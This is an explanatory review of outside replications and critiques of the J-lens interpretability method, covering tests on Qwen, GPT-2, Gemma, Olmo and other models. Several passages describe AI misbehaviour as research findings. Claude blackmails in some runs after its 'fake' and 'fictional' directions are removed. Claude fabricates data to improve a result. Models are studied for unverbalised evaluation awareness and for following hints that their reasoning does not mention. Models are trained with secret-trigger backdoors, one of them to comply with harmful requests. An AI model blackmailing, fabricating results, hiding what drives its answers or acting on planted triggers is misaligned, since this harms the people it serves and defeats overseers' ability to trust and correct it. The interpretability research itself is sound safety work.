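Most of the evidence for the J-lens comes from Claude, whose weights Anthropic has not released, so outside researchers have tested the method on open models. Some but not all of Anthropic's findings hold in those models, and some results depend on how researchers fit the lens or score its readouts.

### Nanda's review and replication

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda separates four claims:

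- Models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory.
- The J-lens finds this memory better than the logit lens does.
- The J-lens is useful in practice, for example in audits.
- The memory resembles the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness.

Nanda accepts the first two, is somewhat persuaded of the third and takes no strong view on the fourth. Nanda is also not convinced of every detail of how the J-space is organised, because some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not generalise to other models.

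Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They had to write new test prompts because Qwen is weaker than Claude.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| English words for concepts in other languages | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| The intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Concentrating on a concept during another task | Moderate success |
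| Swapping the concept that the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| An unnamed concept that a passage evokes | Low score, but relevant words ranked well on inspection |
| Hidden step in a factual question | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The most important difference is in the results for factual questions. In Claude, swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the answer from the hidden step. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, in which case Qwen could combine "French" and "capital" without first identifying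 the country. Swapping the "France" vector would then change the answer only because that vector is part of the one for "Paris".

Nanda thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the experiment or from Qwen's weaker abilities. A missing intermediate result is weak evidence against the lens unless the model can do the sum in one pass.

Nanda also has doubts about some experiments on Claude. Removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" led Claude to misbehave in a few blackmail runs. But removing them also makes Claude less likely to write those words, and a model that has not written "this is a test" may act differently as a result. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never blackmailed anyone, even when it did not mention a test.

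The replication also found that four tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, each representing a whole Chinese phrase, tended to appear after ambiguous sentences. One of them means "what does this mean". Steering Qwen away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. When given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised boiled eggs instead of explaining the pun. However, the researchers used only two prompts for each kind of text and chose them because the tokens were prominent there. Ablating the tokens had little effect. The tokens also appeared after gibberish, so they may simply indicate confusion.

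A commenter on Anthropic's forum post about the paper questioned what the research adds. The commenter argued that researchers already knew the residual stream held meaningful directions, and that the J-lens is a good new way to find them but does not reveal a separate space. On this view, swaps may work on some tasks and not others simply because some concepts line up with single tokens. Nanda replied that the notable part is finding concepts that belong to neither the input nor the output, which researchers had expected but had seen only in scattered examples.

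### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent experimenter compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and found that the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. The first metric was the rank each lens gave to the model's top next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. For a J-lens fitted on 30 sequences, the median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

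Refitting on 150 sequences hardly helped. The median rank was 11,184 at the first layer and 405 at the ninth, and it fell to single digits only at the last layer. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ranking would give a median rank of about 25,000.

The second metric was the probability of the next five tokens, read at layer 9. The logit lens gave these tokens several thousand times the probability that the J-lens did. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the J-lens again gave them less probability than the logit lens, and the gap was larger for the fifth token than for the first. On next-token rank, the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, where the two lenses were practically tied.

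The first metric does not test Anthropic's main claim, since the J-lens was also poor at next-token prediction in Claude. The second is a fairer test, because the J-lens is supposed to capture effects on later text. But it still rewards predicting words that appear in the text, so neither metric would credit a lens for showing "spider" before the model wrote "8".

The small sample is probably not the cause. Ten sequences were nearly enough for Claude, and the refit on 150 made little difference. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, which also takes images, on 1 to 1,000 prompts. Even with one prompt, the similarity between layers showed a broad division into early and late layers, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the one with 1,000.

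Model size is a more plausible explanation, because a small model may not work out the hidden steps that the lens is meant to find. The online chapter *The Jacobian lens* tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters and found that the J-lens beat the logit lens. But the J-lens scored only 0.039 on poetry and 0.053 on association, compared with 0.031 and 0.003 for the logit lens, where a perfect score is 1.

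A separate engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium suggests another problem. The J-lens gave far too much weight to a few directions, which favoured grammar and punctuation over meaning. The analysis corrected this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$J_\ell \to J_\ell + \lambda I$$

With a large enough λ, the result is effectively the logit lens, so some improvement in next-token prediction is unsurprising. At layer 12, however, the blend scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. If this small difference persists in larger samples, the Jacobian contains some useful information that the logit lens lacks.

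The GPT-2 results are good evidence against using an uncorrected J-lens to predict text from small models. Testing the lens on unwritten concepts would require questions that GPT-2 can answer correctly and that have a known hidden step.

### Are the readouts mostly common words?

A commenter called phoenix, also replying to Anthropic's post, argued that readouts partly reflect how common a token is. In GPT-2, the final normalisation adds a fixed vector to the state before the unembedding. Each token $w$ therefore receives a constant bonus $b_w$ whatever the text:

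$$\text{score}_w = u_w \cdot n(J_\ell h_\ell) + b_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding and $n$ is the rest of the normalisation. Suppose the text contributes 2 to the score for "spider" and 0.5 to the score for "the", but "the" has a bonus of 2 and "spider" has none. Although the hidden state favours "spider", "the" ranks first by 2.5 to 2.

phoenix estimated that the bonus has a correlation of about 0.67 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The GPT-2 experimenter measured 0.656 on a sample of 300,000 tokens. Removing the bonus worsened the correct token's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Frequency had therefore improved both lenses' scores, but it did not explain the difference between them, because the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

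The objection does not apply to models such as Qwen and Gemma, which have no such bonus because their normalisation only rescales the state. phoenix also suspects that the bonus inflates Anthropic's estimate that a hidden state contains about 25 J-lens vectors, but that estimate involves only hidden states and J-lens vectors, neither of which includes the bonus.

Nanda raises a related concern about vector length that also applies to other models. If English words have longer unembedding vectors, their scores vary more and they reach the top of the list more often. This could partly explain why English words appear when a model reads Chinese. Comparing each word's score with its usual range across many texts would correct for both vector length and a fixed bonus.

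Common tokens can also make a bad lens look good. When the GPT-2 experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each Jacobian, the J-lens seemed to perform better at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces.

Irrelevant words can recur across layers as well. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret string. They compared the model's weights before and after, extracted the directions that changed most, and read them with the logit lens and the J-lens. Across layers, the highest-ranked whale word had a median rank of 48 with the logit lens and 7 with the J-lens. But when they combined the layers into one list, its rank was 28 with the logit lens and 43 with the J-lens, because the J-lens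 ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, largely avoided this. It averages the slopes separately within eight clusters of similar hidden states, then gives more weight to clusters whose readouts show known intermediate steps. It put a whale word first in the combined list, and it beat the logit lens in all 12 settings that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. Because the lens is fitted using known intermediate steps, success at finding similar steps would be weak evidence for it, but the hidden behaviours here were unrelated to the fitting tasks.

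### Small differences in fitting the lens

The first few tokens of a sequence often have unusually large hidden states, which can distort the average slopes. Nanda's team left out the first four tokens, while Anthropic's published code leaves out 16. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's average rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 with no tokens left out to 1,937 with 16 left out and 408 with 32 left out. Changing this one setting improved the rank about twentyfold, although the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens every time.

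Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's paper describes averaging over later positions, while its code sums over them and then averages over the source positions. In a sequence of three tokens, the first can affect three positions, including its own, the second two and the third one. The sum gives all six effects equal weight. Averaging separately for each source token would give the third token's effect on its own position three times the weight of any effect of the first token, so the fitted lens would reflect same-position effects more strongly.

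Two checks can catch larger errors. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and the calculated slopes should match the measured effect of a small change to the hidden state. The GPT-2 experimenter's code passed both, but the second check can mislead. In a reimplementation for Gemma 2, the calculated and measured slopes differed by 7% with one size of change and 0.5% with a larger one, because rounding errors distorted the measurement for the smaller change.

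### Other models and stages of training

Some observations on open models differ from those on Claude. In Neuronpedia's demonstration, telling Qwen not to think about ocean creatures keeps them out of the readout, whereas in Claude a forbidden concept often appears. When a commenter on Anthropic's post pointed this out, the developer of the demonstration replied that the models and prompts differ, and that the demonstration shows only the top eight words at each layer and position. A forbidden word ranked ninth would therefore seem absent.

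Another commenter swapped "Spanish" for "French" and found that the model sometimes continued the passage in French, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. The comment has too little detail to tell whether the model, the passage or the strength of the swap caused the different result.

Other results are more consistent across models. *jspace lenses* provides lenses for four Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 27B, along with a classifier that uses features of the readouts to predict whether an answer to a trivia question is wrong. Trained on one Gemma model, the classifier distinguished right from wrong answers in the others with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78, after the features were rescaled for each model.

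A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that where the Jacobian lens does not transfer to such a model, the failure can reveal something about the architecture.

There is little evidence yet on how readouts develop during training. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints from three stages of training but provides full Jacobians only for the final model. For each checkpoint, it gives the lens's effect on 32 random directions at one layer. This could show how much the lens changes, but it is not enough to produce word lists.

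*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares the base version of Olmo 3 7B with three later versions, using one lens fitted on the base model for all four. This keeps the measure constant, but if post-training changed how the later layers use a direction, the lens will still label that direction with its word from the base model. Fitting a separate lens for each version would avoid this problem, but differences in the readouts could then come from the lenses as well as from the hidden states.

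### What the early layers contain

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes J-lens readouts from early layers as noisy and hard to interpret. Either these layers contain few concepts with names or the lens cannot read them.

*R-lens* presents evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem. The R-lens leaves the model's own computation unchanged but alters how slopes pass back through it, using three rules:

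- **Normalisation:** this step divides the hidden state by its size, so making the state longer changes nothing and the slope in that direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which keeps the contribution.
- **Products:** some layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the hidden state. If both equal $h = 3$, their product is 9 and its slope is 6. Multiplying the slope by $h$ gives 18, twice the actual output. The R-lens halves the slope, which gives 9.
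- **Activation functions:** many models multiply a number by a factor that depends on that same number. The R-lens treats the factor as a constant.

The R-lens divides up the output the model actually produced, while the J-lens estimates what a small change to the hidden state would do.

On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, on the token "sushi". The J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens also produced far fewer "trash tokens", such as rows of asterisks and fragments like "euw".

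The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but it found more intermediate concepts in the larger ones. The improvement was biggest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, however, the published R-lens for this model was chosen from several variants because it gave the best readings, which may account for some of the improvement. The R-lens also did better in other larger models that did not need such a choice, so the choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

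These results show that early layers contain more nameable information than the J-lens suggests, but not that the model has already worked out an intermediate step. "Japan" is so closely associated with "sushi" that it may be part of how the model represents that word from the start. In most models, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept did reduce accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. But the researchers removed these directions at the second-to-last token of the prompt, so this does not test whether the model needed "Japan" at "sushi".

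Averaging may hide other information at any depth. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average Jacobian can be unlike any of the individual ones. The size of its response to a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first of the three factors is the average size of the direction's effect on the final state. The other two range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across contexts. For example, a direction that raises one output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it has a clear effect in every context. In four open models, J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

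Averaging across positions could be one reason the J-lens misses the character count that Claude uses to break lines. The count matters mainly near the end of a line, so averaging would weaken its measured effect.

### From a word list to an explanation

Readers can easily invent a story to explain a list of related words. Commenters on Anthropic's post discussed a case in which Qwen answered "No" to a question about itself while "absolutely" appeared in the readout. One interpretation was that Qwen secretly thought of itself as a misaligned liar, but "absolutely" can also begin "absolutely not", and most layers showed words of denial.

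Another reader pointed out that the state at "No" helps produce the token *after* "No". Anyone looking for what led to the answer has to examine the state at the token before it.

Predictions of upcoming words can also look like hidden thoughts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude alters data to get a better result. A commenter noticed that the first readouts included "improved", which was the next word, and that signs of fabrication appeared only later.

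Blind labelling would help to prevent such mistakes. A judge could receive ten readouts and ten prompts in random order and try to match them. Guessing would get one right on average. The test would have to exclude words from the prompts, or the judge could match many readouts by spotting repeated words. It would suit open-ended cases such as planted search results, where the reader normally sees the text next to the readout. The open-model tests described here rely mainly on target words, which a program can score without interpreting the readout.

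Target words are most convincing when researchers choose them in advance. A commenter on Nanda's review did this with Qwen2.5-7B, which received multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The commenter tested whether the J-lens could detect when the model had followed the hint, using only cases where the model's written reasoning did not mention the hint. The commenter chose the words using two phrasings of the hint, registered the test, and then ran it on 282 examples with three other phrasings. The J-lens had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance.

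As a control, the commenter removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The commenter describes the resulting AUROC of 0.591 as chance, but its confidence interval of 0.532 to 0.659 is entirely above 0.5. Some of the signal may therefore come from the questions themselves, for example if the model is more likely to follow hints on harder questions.

The choice of words in a readout's word list can change the result considerably. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that emits a marker, so its labels did not depend on another reading of the model's hidden states. At the start of the assistant's turn, Anthropic's readout predicted the marker with a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks. A longer word list reached 0.717 but was still near chance on one benchmark. Anthropic's score had agreed much better with a natural-language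 autoencoder in Claude, but that comparison had no independent labels.

A longer list of target tokens is also more likely to contain a high-ranking token by chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues used between one and 15 targets, depending on the behaviour they were looking for. In a random ranking of 72,558 tokens, a single target would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th.

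Shuffling the input, as in the protein tests, checks whether a readout depends on the order of the text. To test what a model has learned, a better control is a second model with similar training. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one such control for each hidden behaviour, using the same prompts, including the secret trigger, but with normal answers. In one case, they trained a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. Words related to refusal ranked highly in that model's readouts, but they ranked just as highly in the control, which had learned to refuse those requests.
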